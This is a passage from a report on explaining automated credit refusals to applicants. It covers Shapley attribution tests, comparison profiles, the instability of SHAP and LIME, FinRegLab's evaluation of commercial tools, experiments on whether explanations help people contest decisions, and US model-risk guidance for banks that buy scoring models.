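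Shanklin and colleagues' proof uses a small constructed model with four factors, here called A, B, C and D, each either adverse or harmless. An applicant whose four factors are all adverse has a score of 20. Making only A harmless lowers her score by 12, while making only B, C or D harmless lowers it by 3, 2 or 1 respectively. The table compares three explanations of her score, each naming the two factors with the largest shares.

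| Factors named | Shares of A, B, C, D | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B and C | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C and D | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation does best on each test. The explanation that names A and B has an infidelity of zero because its shares match the four single changes exactly. But an applicant with only A and B adverse would score 1, so these two factors alone account for little of the score of 20. C and D do best on comprehensiveness for the same reason, since removing both leaves only A and B and the score falls from 20 to 1. Removing C or D alone hardly changes the score. The model is not especially strange, since its score never falls when a factor turns from harmless to adverse.

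Shanklin and colleagues argue that the tests disagree because a list of factors can be read as more than one claim. "Missed payment; share of card limits in use" could mean that the applicant would have scored better without these two facts, or that these two facts were enough to get her rejected. Both claims are about the model, and either can be true without the other. On this view, finding the most precise test cannot settle the disagreement. A lender first has to decide what it means by the list in its letter, and then choose a test that fits that meaning.

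This is persuasive for lists of factors, which are all that Shanklin and colleagues examine. It also makes explanation tools harder for buyers to judge. A supplier may have tried several tests and reported only the best result, so one good result shows little unless the supplier can also say why that test suits a refusal letter.

### When two factors count only together

The choice has practical effects when factors reinforce each other. In Shanklin and colleagues' credit example, a short credit history and high card use add 4 to an applicant's log-odds of default, but only when both are present. Late payment adds 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the record. The Shapley calculation splits the joint 4 equally:

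| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late payment | 3 | 3 |
| Recent enquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| High card use | 2 | 4 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons would name late payment and enquiries, but correcting either of the factors it leaves out would help the applicant more than correcting either one it names. If the credit bureau had recorded her card use wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check that entry, even though it mattered most.

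Splitting the joint effect makes the Shapley shares add up to exactly 9.5, which is how much worse the applicant is than the reference profile. The single corrections in the last column add up to 13.5 because they count the joint effect twice. The Shapley shares are the right basis for a notice if "principal reasons" means the factors responsible for the largest shares of the difference. Neither Regulation B nor its official interpretation defines the term that way or explains how to treat an effect that two factors produce together.

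Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone fails in a different case. Suppose the model adds a penalty if *either* high card use or a short history is present, and the applicant has both. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place because the other still triggers it, so both factors get a value of zero, however large the penalty is. If the penalty were 10, a two-reason notice based on single corrections would again list late payment and enquiries, and would omit the source of almost two thirds of the difference. The Shapley calculation would give card use and history 5 each, so the notice would list both.

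Shanklin and colleagues do not offer a rule that handles both cases. A notice with four reasons would name all four factors in either case, so the difficulty arises mainly in models with more adverse factors than a letter can list. A lender can at least find the applicants for whom the two rankings differ. Calculating exact Baseline Shapley shares already requires running the model with each single correction, so comparing the rankings takes almost no extra computation. Someone can then review those applicants' cases before the letters go out.

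### Whom to compare the applicant with

Every removal in these tests and calculations depends on the reference profile. The Wells Fargo procedure allows any profile the lender would approve. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the approval line, for three reasons. First, a notice explains why the lender refused an applicant it might have approved, so the natural comparison is with someone who barely qualified. Second, the first of the CFPB's two example methods makes the same comparison. Third, the notice is meant to teach applicants where they fell short of qualifying, and comparing them with an excellent borrower does this badly.

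The Wells Fargo researchers' demonstration shows the risk, because their reference profile was far safer than the model required. Compared with such a borrower, an applicant can be marked down heavily on a factor where she already does as well as many people who got the loan, and she might spend a year improving it needlessly.

Even if a refused applicant is compared only with people near the approval threshold, someone has to choose which people, because applicants with different records can get similar scores. Sudjianto and Burakov give an example from their simulated records of a refused applicant who had a recent serious late payment and used 53% of her card limits. Her record and the model stayed the same, but the leading factor depended on the comparison group. It was her late payment when she was compared with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed. It was her card borrowing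 when the narrow passers had payment histories more like hers and used 27% of their limits on average.

Comparing her with people who passed despite similar late payments shows what she could still improve, which is useful because she cannot undo a late payment. But this comparison largely hides the effect of payment history, so a lender that relied on it alone might leave out something that counted heavily against her. The broad group is the safer choice for the legal notice.

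A lender should also choose its reference group before it sees the refusals it has to explain, and keep a record of the choice. Otherwise it could pick whichever comparison produces the least embarrassing reason for each refusal, and every calculation would still be correct.

### Different methods and repeated runs

Calculated reasons can also change even when the applicant's details stay the same. SHAP compares an applicant with a sample of other borrowers, so a different sample can give a different result. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured this variation in several kinds of model trained on public data, including two credit datasets, Give Me Some Credit (45,000 records and ten inputs) and German Credit (988 records and 16 inputs). They explained each prediction five times with the same trained model, drawing a new sample of 100 borrowers each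 time, a sample size commonly used in the official SHAP tutorials.

With one type of neural network on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, two runs disagreed about an applicant's leading factor in 42.9% of comparisons. Choosing the 100 borrowers more carefully reduced this to 32.0%. The leading factor was much steadier on German Credit, where the usual one came first in about 96% to 97% of runs. However, the three leading factors still differed by more than the researchers' benchmark in 28% of comparisons on German Credit, compared with 49% on Give Me Some Credit.

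The shares themselves changed little. When Hwang and colleagues measured the overall distance between two sets of shares, almost none of the comparisons exceeded the benchmark. If several factors have nearly equal shares, a tiny change can reorder them, so a lender that monitors only the size of the changes will miss the reordering. Confident predictions don't guarantee stable rankings either. For several models on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the rankings varied more for applicants whose default probability was above 90% or below 10% than for borderline applicants.

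These figures come from the least stable type of model in the study, and a letter that lists four reasons in no particular order would hide some of the switching. A larger sample also reduces the switching, but it takes more computing time. Explaining 9,000 predictions once, with 100 borrowers in the sample, took about 24 hours on a powerful graphics processor. A lender that uses one fixed reference profile and a handful of grouped factors can run every combination without drawing a sample, so it will get the same reasons each time it explains the same decision with the same model.

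Reasons that stay the same across repeated runs are not necessarily right. When Hwang and colleagues replaced the random sample with a small set of typical borrowers, repeated runs agreed closely. But in 78% to 90% of comparisons on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the three leading factors differed by more than the benchmark from those calculated with all the training records. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) notes that fidelity and stability are distinct properties.

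Retraining the model can also change the explanations. On the German Credit dataset, retraining generally changed them more than drawing a new sample did, probably because training on fewer than a thousand records is less reliable. This variation is not a fault in the explanation, because a retrained model may use the data differently. But two applicants with identical records can receive different reasons if the lender retrains its model between their applications.

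Different methods also disagree. On the German Credit data, three versions of SHAP had the same ten leading inputs, but LIME shared only six of them, according to *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025). LIME's stability also depends on the model it explains. In *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026), its stability score on the same data (higher is steadier) ranged from 0.636 for one package of boosted trees to 0.791 for a random forest, which averages many separately grown trees.

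*Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) reports that when SHAP and LIME were applied to a neural network, their average scores were low enough to count as highly unstable, including on home equity credit data. The researchers therefore left both out when they combined several explanations into one, whereas Pratama and Tseng had averaged SHAP and LIME.

SHAP and LIME measure somewhat different things, as do sufficiency and comprehensiveness, so disagreement between methods does not prove that one is wrong. But a refused applicant receives only one explanation and does not know that another standard method would have produced a different one.

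### FinRegLab's test of commercial tools

Most lenders that buy a model do not write their own explanation software. FinRegLab, a US non-profit research organisation, worked with Stanford researchers to test the tools on sale. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) say they knew of no other public, independent evaluation of such tools in consumer lending. The later studies above tested published methods rather than suppliers' products.

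The team used a credit bureau's records of more than 600,000 people who applied for credit cards in 2011 and 2012. It built four models to predict serious card default or bankruptcy within two years. A logistic regression and a small neural network used 44 inputs each, while boosted trees and a larger neural network used 652 each. The team then drew 3,000 applicants whom the boosted trees would have refused because their predicted default probability was above 10%, and had five companies and four open-source tools identify four factors behind each refusal.

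Nobody knew the true reasons, so the researchers used two indirect tests. In the first, they checked whether the model would also refuse other applicants who resembled the refused applicant on the four named factors. In the second, they changed those factors in the refused applicant's favour and measured how far her predicted default probability fell. They compared that fall with the effect of changing factors chosen at random, or factors closely correlated with the named ones.

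Some tools did well on both tests, for both simple and complex models, while others did no better than picking factors at random. All the successful tools used SHAP and named the factors with the largest positive values, meaning those that raised the applicant's predicted risk most. The weaker tools either used LIME or ranked SHAP values by size and ignored their sign. They performed adequately on the simple models but poorly on the complex ones. Ignoring the sign can produce a wrong reason for refusal, because a factor that lowered the applicant's predicted risk, such as a long record of punctual payment, can also have a very large value.

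The successful tools mostly agreed with one another. When they differed on the complex models, it was often because they had selected different inputs from the same family, such as mortgage payments 30, 60 or 90 days late. Most of these disagreements disappeared when the researchers accounted for such families and correlations. This supports the Wells Fargo practice of grouping related inputs. It also suggests that some of the disagreement in the academic studies would make no difference to an applicant whose letter said only "late mortgage payments".

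The two tests gave different impressions of even the good tools. Most applicants who resembled the refused person on the named factors would also have been refused, which suggests that the tools had found what mattered. But changing those four factors alone lowered the predicted risk only modestly. A model with 652 inputs gives each of them little weight, and people with one adverse value tend to have others. Similar applicants share those other adverse values, which stay in place when only four values are changed.

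The tools showed the same limit in another task. Six companies tried to find a realistic way for each of the 3,000 applicants to gain approval within 12 months, ideally with no more than four changes. They knew which inputs could change in that time and how much people's records typically changed. The tools did better with the simple models. For the complex models, the proposed changes often failed to reverse the refusal unless the researchers allowed many changes or impractically large ones.

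The study shows that some tools work well, but a lender cannot assume that the one it bought does. The tests are relative, so they show which tools beat random choice but not whether any tool found the true main reasons. The bureau required the team to hide the names of some inputs, so nobody could test how technical factors become the sentences in a letter. The funders included JPMorgan Chase and the Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth, which have an interest in the answer, although the report does publish the tools' failures.

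### The case for interpretable models

All these difficulties come from explaining a model with a separate procedure. Critics of that approach propose using a model that doesn't need one, such as a scorecard, a short decision tree, or an additive model that gives each input its own curve and adds up the results. A post hoc explanation that matched a complex model perfectly would be as complicated as the model, so a simpler one must be wrong for some applicants, and the lender does not know which. Research cited in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* has shown that a firm can also produce misleading post hoc explanations that make a biased model look harmless.

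The electrician's scorecard shows what a lender gains from an additive model. There is no joint effect to divide among the factors, and the three tests that contradicted each other above agree. Compared with applicants just above the pass mark, she lost more points on card use and the missed payment than on any other pair of rows. Those two factors therefore rank first whether the tester removes them or keeps only them, and the points predict every change in her score exactly.

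Even with an interpretable model, the bank still has to decide whom to compare her with and add combined effects by hand. If a short history raises risk only when card use is also high, a plain scorecard will misjudge some applicants unless its designers noticed the pattern and added a row for it. Too many such rows would make the scorecard as hard to read as the model it replaced.

The main objection to simple models is that they predict less well. In FinRegLab's study, the logistic regression had an AUC of 0.820 and the boosted trees 0.871. The boosted trees therefore made about 28% fewer mistakes in ranking defaulters against borrowers who repaid, which is a large gain for a lender with millions of customers.

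But the boosted trees had 652 inputs and the regression only 44, so interpretability alone does not explain the gap in performance. When the small neural network used the same 44 inputs as the regression, it did slightly worse, with an AUC of 0.802. This suggests that much of the boosted trees' advantage came from their additional inputs, though it is weak evidence about neural networks in general because the researchers tuned both small models by hand.

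The models that companies supplied support the same conclusion. One company used only 20 inputs and a method it designed to be easier to interpret. Blattner and colleagues do not say which result belongs to which company, but all six company models had an AUC between 0.844 and 0.871. The 20-input model therefore did better than the regression and came within 0.027 of the best model in the study. The company did not disclose its method, so outsiders cannot judge how interpretable the model was.

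These results do not fairly compare the best interpretable model with the best complex one. FinRegLab did not set out to assess the value of interpretable models. It also warns that its regression was probably more complex than the models lenders used before machine learning, so a bank that still uses an old scorecard might gain more than 0.051 by switching.

Those who prefer complex models reply that accuracy benefits applicants. A more accurate model can approve people whom a cruder one would wrongly refuse, and refuse loans that would have ended in default. In FinRegLab's tests, the more complex models were generally more accurate and also did better on measures of disparity between racial groups. The researchers also deny that the failed paths to approval count against complexity. In their view, the difficulty arises because financial circumstances are connected in the real world, and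 a model with few inputs misses many of the ways people actually become creditworthy.

The reply is right that a simple model can hide things. The reasons given by a four-row scorecard are completely faithful to its calculation, even if it omits the maintenance contract that makes the electrician a good risk. Faithful reasons still help her when the decision is bad, because she can see what the bank overlooked and object. A more accurate model helps her less if it refuses her for reasons that nobody can state reliably.

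The reply does not show that a lender needs a complex model for accuracy. A lender can check by training an interpretable model on the same inputs and comparing the two on its own past loans. If the difference is small, the lender loses little accuracy by choosing the model whose reasons it can read directly. If the complex model is much more accurate, the simpler one harms the applicants it would refuse and the complex one would accept. The lender then has to show that its explanation tool does better than chance on the model it actually uses.

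## Do explanations help the clients who receive them?

An accurate explanation may still be of little use to the client. In experiments, explanations usually make people feel better informed, but whether they also help people notice a mistake, contest a refusal or get the loan next time depends on what they contain. Most of this evidence comes from people who only imagined a refusal, so it is better evidence of how people read explanations than of what they do after a real refusal.

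### Understanding a refusal

In *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, John-Mathews (2021) asked 400 adults in France to imagine that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500 over 26 months. One group received no explanation. A second saw a points scorecard, a third saw Shapley values for the six facts the algorithm used, and a fourth saw two counterfactual explanations, which gave the loan amount and the loan length at which the decision would have changed. Participants rated their own understanding and then answered two test questions on each topic.

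| Average result | No explanation | Scorecard | Shapley values | Counterfactuals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Felt they understood the algorithm (1 to 7) | 4.06 | 4.90 | 4.45 | 3.98 |
| Knew whether a fact had helped or hurt (0 to 2) | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| Felt able to change their application (1 to 7) | 3.97 | 4.84 | 4.46 | 4.86 |
| Knew which changes would help (0 to 2) | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
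| Could predict the effect of other changes (0 to 2) | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

People who saw Shapley values were best at identifying which facts had counted for or against them. They also felt more able to change their application, but in the test they did barely better than people with no explanation. The values showed how much the length of the loan mattered, but not which length the bank would have accepted.

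The counterfactual group knew more about useful changes, but was worse than the group without an explanation at predicting the effects of other changes. John-Mathews suggests that the two facts in the explanation drew attention away from the rest. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people who judged loan applications with an AI system's help also reported understanding counterfactuals less well than explanations based on factors.

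The scorecard's large lead in the French experiment was partly due to the model's odd behaviour. To improve their chances, participants had to ask for €3,500, more than twice the original amount, and asking for €1,000 was the wrong answer. Common sense therefore misled participants who had no explanation. The scorecard's lead would probably have been smaller with a model that behaved as people expect.

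### Noticing that a decision is wrong

The largest experiment comes from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, showed 8,860 UK adults five invented credit applications. Participants imagined being the applicant and either accepted or challenged the algorithm's decision. They earned money for each correct answer.

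Three of the five decisions were wrongful refusals. In one, the algorithm counted a debt collection account that the applicant did not have. In another, it refused someone with an income of £180,000 solely because of past debt collection accounts. In the third, it ignored relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

Every participant saw the applicant's details and one of four explanations. The data list gave all the information available to the algorithm, with its sources and the averages for past applicants, but did not show which information had affected the decision. The factor list gave only the factors the algorithm had considered, with the importance of each and the direction of its effect. A third version added sources and averages to the factor list, and a fourth also added the exact decision rule. The table gives the percentage of participants who judged each case correctly.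 Some figures may be off by one percentage point because of rounding.

| | Data list | Factor list | Factors with sources and averages | The same plus the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All five cases | 82 | 79 | 78 | 75 |
| Correct refusal | 94 | 95 | 93 | 93 |
| Wrong record | 92 | 94 | 95 | 93 |
| Too much weight on one factor | 77 | 71 | 71 | 59 |
| Relevant facts ignored | 51 | 40 | 36 | 31 |
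| Felt confident about challenging a wrong decision | 72 | 78 | 76 | 76 |

Explaining how the algorithm worked made people more confident and, on average, less accurate. A list of factors helped slightly when the record was wrong, perhaps because there was less to read. But it made people less likely to challenge bad reasoning, and showing the exact rule made them even less likely to do so. People who saw only the data list accepted the correct refusal about as often as everyone else, so they were not simply more suspicious.

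Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see a rule check whether the algorithm followed it and stop asking whether the rule is sensible. They did not design the experiment to test this idea, and they had no group without an explanation, so the results do not show that a factor list is worse than no explanation. In the two cases of bad reasoning, a decision counted as wrong if it differed from the researchers' prediction of missed payments. Few real applicants have incomes as strongly in their favour as the applicants in these cases.

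The results suggest that the electrician needs different information to find different mistakes. If the missed payment belongs to another woman, she can spot the error quickly from a short list of factors. If the bank overlooked her new maintenance contract, she can find that out only by seeing all the data it considered. A US adverse action notice resembles the short list of factors. The free credit report that often comes with it is closer to the full list of data, although it covers only the bureau's data. An applicant who wants to find both kinds of mistake should read both documents.

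### Contesting a discriminatory refusal

A second experiment in *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability* (John-Mathews, 2021) tested whether explanations expose discrimination. John-Mathews gave 800 people the same four kinds of explanation. Half faced a refusal based on the details of a real woman whom the model would have accepted if she had been a man. The other half faced a refusal from a model that did not use the applicant's sex.

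Among people refused because of sex, 55% of those given no explanation criticised the decision when invited to comment, compared with 38% of those who saw counterfactuals. In the same two groups, 58% and 37% wanted to contest the decision, though this second difference could be due to chance. The counterfactuals included only the amount and length of the loan, because an applicant can change those, and so were identical for the discriminatory and the ordinary refusal. The Shapley values included sex, and people who saw them trusted the discriminatory decision less than the ordinary one and considered it less fair.

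John-Mathews concludes that a company that tests explanations on its customers and keeps the one that draws the fewest complaints will tend to choose one that conceals discrimination. He did not observe companies doing this, but they have an incentive to. The problem is the choice of counterfactuals, not the method, since "you would have got the loan if you were a man" is also a counterfactual and would have exposed the discrimination at once. The CJEU has not specified which changes a firm must report. A lender should therefore also run the calculation for facts the client cannot change, and disclose any that would have reversed the decision.

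### Must a lender justify its refusal as well?

Górski doubts that any explanation of how a model works gives clients what they need to contest a decision. He argues that engineers developed the methods for calculating reasons to improve their own models. In earlier research, he showed lawyers the output of such methods, including texts with the most influential passages marked, and the lawyers were unsure what to do with it. He argues that a lender that passes similar output to a client formally complies with the law but leaves the client no better off.

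Górski compares the lender to a judge. We expect a judge to set out the facts and the law and show how her conclusion follows from them, not to describe what happened in her brain. If she relied on an expert, it isn't enough for her to say that the expert decided. Górski wants the same from a bank that relies on a score. In the electrician's case, the bank would have to explain which lending rules it applied and why one missed payment makes a £12,000 loan too risky for someone who has been its customer for seven years. He also cites guidelines endorsed by the European Data Protection Board, a body of the EU's data protection authorities, under which a firm should explain why it considers each category of data relevant.

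The FCA experiment gives this argument some indirect support. People who saw the exact rule were worse at noticing that it was a bad one, and a lender that had to defend its rule would at least draw their attention to whether the rule was good. However, neither Belton and colleagues nor John-Mathews showed anyone this kind of justification, so it may not work better in practice. A persuasive defence of a bad rule could also make people even less likely to challenge it.

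A more serious objection is that a justification can hide the real reason for a refusal, as the false reasons given by Citibank's staff did. A bank using the discriminatory model from John-Mathews's experiment could easily defend its refusal by citing the loan's length and the applicant's employment record. The Shapley values caused distrust because they came from the model and listed sex as a factor.

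One of Górski's examples supports this. American courts accepted a secret program for predicting whether offenders would commit further crimes, partly because the decision also had a separate rationale. A separate justification can therefore protect a model from scrutiny. Górski adds that a language model could draft justifications from the case data, but admits that such models state falsehoods convincingly. He hopes to limit this with logical rules written by experts.

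The objection shows that the bank has to calculate and record the model's actual reasons before defending those same reasons, not that clients can do without a justification. If the bank cannot defend a reason, it should reconsider the refusal. A bank whose model had refused a woman because of her sex would have to justify using sex as a factor, which it could not lawfully do.

### Getting the loan next time

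*Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) distinguishes between two questions a client might ask, "Why was I refused?" and "How can I improve my chances?" Many researchers now work on the second, but they often test their methods without any borrowers. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026), for example, uses randomly generated user preferences and has no feedback from real users. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) separates whether people follow such advice from whether it improves their situation, and examines only whether they follow it.

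Evidence about real behaviour is scarce. The most relevant large field experiment, reported in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2019), involved 406,994 student loan borrowers in the United States. All of them could log in to the lender's website to see their credit score and two reasons for it. The lender emailed about 90% of them every quarter to tell them they could do this.

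After a year, 17.5% of the borrowers who received no emails had recently been at least 30 days late with a payment. Among those who received emails, the share was 0.7 percentage points lower, and credit scores averaged 0.7 points higher. These differences are small partly because the emails increased the share of borrowers who looked at the page by only about 8 percentage points. Assuming the emails had no other effect, Homonoff and colleagues estimate that looking at the page reduced the share of late payers by 9 percentage points and raised credit scores by 8.2 points. The effect on late payments was no longer statistically significant after two years, but the effect on scores lasted.

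The reasons themselves may have contributed little, because late payments also fell among borrowers whose reasons, such as the age of their accounts, gave them nothing to act on. In a follow-up survey, borrowers who had received the emails were less likely to overestimate their score, but no better at identifying good credit habits, which most people already knew. It seems that many borrowers needed to know their score more than they needed advice. This is less likely to be true of refused applicants, who have just received bad news about their credit standing and may have more pressing problems than an occasional late payment.

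A refused applicant may also do better by applying to another lender than by changing anything. Günsberg and Kuhnen (2026), in *Learning How To Borrow in a Fintech World*, examined 730,000 applications on online loan marketplaces and found that the same applicant received widely differing terms from different lenders. The electrician's refusal letter describes one bank's model, so neither a factor list nor a counterfactual shows whether another bank may give less weight to her missed payment.

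### The difference between an explanation and advice

A change that wins approval may leave the client worse off. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* gives the example of a bank that offers to approve a loan if the applicant extends his mortgage from 10 to 20 years. Suppose the electrician's bank would lend her £12,000 over six years but not over three. At 10% interest, her monthly payment would fall from about £387 to £222, but she would pay about £4,000 in interest instead of £1,900. If the bank tells her only that it would have approved a six-year loan, she has accurate information but not enough to decide whether to accept one.

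German law distinguishes information from advice, as *Automated Credit Advice for Retail Customers* (Damar-Blanken and Yücedağ, 2026) explains. Information lets a client judge for herself whether a loan suits her. Advice is a personal recommendation, which an adviser may give only after asking about the client's needs, finances and aims, and assessing the risks. Lenders generally have no duty to advise. Even a well-informed client often can't tell whether a recommended loan suits her until she has had it for some time, so she has to trust the adviser's honesty and competence.

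Their study uses legal analysis and interviews with experts, so it does not measure how clients fare. But the distinction matters for automated explanations, because a sentence such as "reduce your card balances and apply again" sounds like advice even though the bank has checked only whether the model would approve her. The bank may also profit from a particular suggestion. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) discusses advertisements based on explanations, and a client who has just read that she was denied a loan because of her card debts is an obvious target for companies selling debt consolidation.

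### Advice that goes out of date

By the time a client has acted on a counterfactual explanation, the bank may have retrained its model or raised its pass mark, and the client's income or debts may have changed. If the electrician cut her card use to 40%, she would only just reach the pass mark, so she would be refused again if the bank had raised it by one point.

Other applicants' efforts can have the same effect. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon and Radanović, 2025) studies cases where applicants compete for a limited number of places. Suppose a lender can fund 100 loans a month and the hundredth-best applicant scores 180. The lender tells 50 refused applicants to reach 180, and they all do. If they return the next month alongside a similar group of new applicants, about 150 people qualify for 100 loans. The pass mark rises, and applicants who raised their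 scores to exactly 180, as the lender advised, are the first to be refused.

Ceccon and Radanović train a program by trial and error to recommend changes that should remain sufficient for a set period. The client may have to do more, because the recommendations must allow for a rise in the pass mark. Lenders that approve everyone who meets a fixed risk limit have less of this problem, though they still change their models. A lender could also promise, for example, to approve the electrician if her card use falls to 40% within six months and nothing else in her file gets worse. It would then bear the risk of its own model changes, which it could limit by keeping the period short.

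### Does disclosure invite gaming?

Lenders worry that applicants who know the reasons for a decision will improve their scores without becoming safer borrowers. An applicant who pays off her credit cards with her brother's money, for example, could run up the same debts again once she has the loan. If many people did this, low card balances would predict repayment less well. The lender would make more bad loans and might raise its rates for everyone, including applicants who hadn't tried to raise their scores.

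The risk that applicants will game the decision depends on the factor and on how much the lender discloses. Applicants can avoid new late payments only by paying on time, which is what the lender wants. They can more easily manipulate their card balances for a month, but a lender can use the average over a longer period. A general reason such as "share of card limits in use" also reveals less than an exact threshold, which would let applicants work out how little they need to do.

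Experience with credit scores suggests that lenders can disclose general reasons without making a score useless. By 2018, more than 250 million US consumer accounts included free access to a FICO score and the two main reasons behind it. The formula stayed secret, and lenders still use the scores widely. In the student loan experiment, borrowers' late payments fell as their scores rose, so the higher scores at least partly reflected better repayment.

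However, Homonoff and colleagues could see only what lenders report to credit bureaus. They warn that borrowers may have focused on whatever affects their score and neglected their savings or income. For example, a borrower who follows the lender's reasons in good faith and drains her emergency savings to pay off her credit cards before applying may be less able to repay the loan if her van breaks down.

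## What must a bank understand about a model it builds or buys?

A bank can give a client only the reasons it has. Suppose the supplier of the electrician's credit model returns only her score of 140. The bank knows that she needed 180, but it can't tell that her card use and missed payment lost her the most points, because the table of points is on the supplier's computers. An American bank would still owe her the reasons, because the rules on refusal letters make no exception for lenders whose suppliers withhold them.

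The bank could try to work out the reasons without seeing inside the model. Baseline Shapley needs only the model's output for mixed records, and the electrician's four facts produce only 16 of them. But the supplier has to let the bank run those records, and a licence can prevent this by forbidding the bank to probe the model or by charging heavily for each score. The method also fails if the supplier adds data that the bank never sees. If the model used the supplier's own database of how often applicants had moved house, the bank could vary every fact in its file without discovering that the electrician's three moves had counted against her.

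A bank that builds its own model has the formula and the training data, and can question the developers while they work there. It may still struggle to explain the results if the developers chose a large neural network. A bank that buys a model must also agree on its access to information about the model before it signs the contract, while it can still choose another supplier.

### The American guidance of April 2026

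In 2011, American supervisors set out what they expected of banks' models in guidance known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the FDIC replaced it with SR 26-2. Both documents concern model risk, which the agencies now define as the potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models. They do not cover how to explain refusals to applicants, but a bank that follows the guidance will learn much of what it needs to write its refusal letters.

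Developers should first state the model's purpose clearly, because a model that is accurate at one task can be risky at another. Suppose the supplier designed the electrician's model to predict which card customers will miss payments within a year, but the bank wants to use it to predict which sole traders will repay a five-year van loan. Under the guidance, the bank should consider analysing the new use and its limits further, and check whether its existing controls are adequate.

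The agencies also expect "effective challenge", meaning criticism by people who did not build the model. They need enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them and enough influence in the bank to have the model changed. A supplier's report on its own model may be useful evidence, but it isn't independent, because the supplier wants to sell the model.

Validators then judge whether the model's design is sound. With a scorecard, they can examine the theory, for example by checking whether each item has a sensible connection with repayment. For some other models, the agencies consider "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" more practical. Interpretability measures, such as feature attributions, indicate which inputs drive the results, while benchmarking compares the results with another model's. A bank that relies on benchmarking alone could reasonably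 conclude that a model predicts well without learning why it refuses applicants, and would then have no reasons to give in a refusal letter.

SR 26-2 is not enforceable. The agencies promise not to criticise a bank for departing from it, but they may act against violations of law, or unsafe practices, that result from poor management of model risk. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it can also matter to a smaller bank that has many complex models or does unusual business. Small banks owe their applicants accurate reasons just as large banks do. They probably have fewer specialists who can test a bought model, so the threshold leaves out many of the lenders that depend most on their suppliers.

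The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, also rescinded several older documents, including 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models and the examiners' handbook that had defined explainability. SR 26-2 does not provide a replacement definition.

### Following one bought model

What a bank must do with a model determines most of what it should obtain from its supplier, though no single rule lists everything.

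| Stage | What the bank needs | What the supplier can usually withhold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contract | The model's purpose, the kind of borrower it was built for, its inputs and their sources, and the right to test it | The formula and the source code |
| Validation | The dates and make-up of the training data, the supplier's test results, and scores for the bank's own past loans | Individual training records and the model's weights |
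| Use | The score, the model version, the values used for this applicant, and either the reasons or permission to run altered records | Exact thresholds and the weights of other factors |
| Monitoring | Notice of changes before they take effect, and of faults found elsewhere | The names and data of other customers |

The agencies accept that a supplier may withhold its code, data or methodology, but they consider that the principles of model risk management still apply. Sound practice includes learning about the model's concept, design, development data and performance. The bank can validate the model itself or hire someone else to. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell says SR 26-2 has streamlined what supervisors expect here. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that under the 2011 guidance, a bank with limited information might have to rely more on benchmarking and on sensitivity analysis, which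 means changing the inputs and watching the output.

A bank can learn a good deal about a model without seeing its formula, by comparing the model's scores with the bank's own repayment records. Suppose the bank sends the supplier 20,000 applications from three years ago, all of which led to loans. The model predicts 1,200 defaults, close to the 1,220 in the bank's records. But among the 1,000 self-employed borrowers, the model predicts 50 defaults and there were 90. The overall total does not show this weakness.

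A bank can trust a test of a supplier's model on its own past loans only if the supplier has disclosed which data it used for training. If the supplier trained the model on the same loans, perhaps through a credit bureau to which the bank reports, the training data already included the outcomes the model is meant to predict. The bank should therefore test the model on loans made after those in the training data. It also needs the information available on the day of each application, because a record updated after a default would reveal the outcome.

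A bank that finds a weakness in a supplier's model might correct it with an "overlay", an adjustment to the model's output. Suppose it deducts 20 points from every self-employed applicant. A plumber who scores 190 on the supplier's model now has 170 and is refused. The supplier's software can list the factors that lowered his original score, but not the bank's deduction, without which he would have passed. The bank has to combine its own adjustments with the supplier's reasons before it writes to him. It might also reconsider the overlay, because the deduction is the same however careful the applicant is.

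The supplier may change the model after the bank starts using it. To detect this, the bank can keep a few hundred old applications and resubmit them unchanged every month. If a score changes, the supplier has probably altered the model or the data it adds. The bank should also store the model's version number with each decision. Otherwise, if the electrician complains in June about a refusal in March, the bank may calculate the reasons from a version that wasn't used to assess her.

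Even a careful bank may find that no supplier will tell it enough about a model, and supervisors disagree about what should happen then. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that, under Japan's guidance, validation may have to rest on the best available information. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates, however, tells firms that a third-party model they don't fully understand is not fit for purpose.

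In September 2026, American agencies proposed more flexible guidance on suppliers of all kinds to replace their 2023 guidance. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) shows that they extended the comment period in November. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* explains that the agencies thought banks had read the earlier text as a set of requirements and applied it too broadly. The proposal would let a bank accept some remaining risk where reducing it is impractical or alternatives are limited. This flexibility makes sense for risks that fall on the bank, but the risk that the electrician's letter gives the wrong reasons falls on her, and the bank can't accept it for her.

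### What the law makes suppliers disclose

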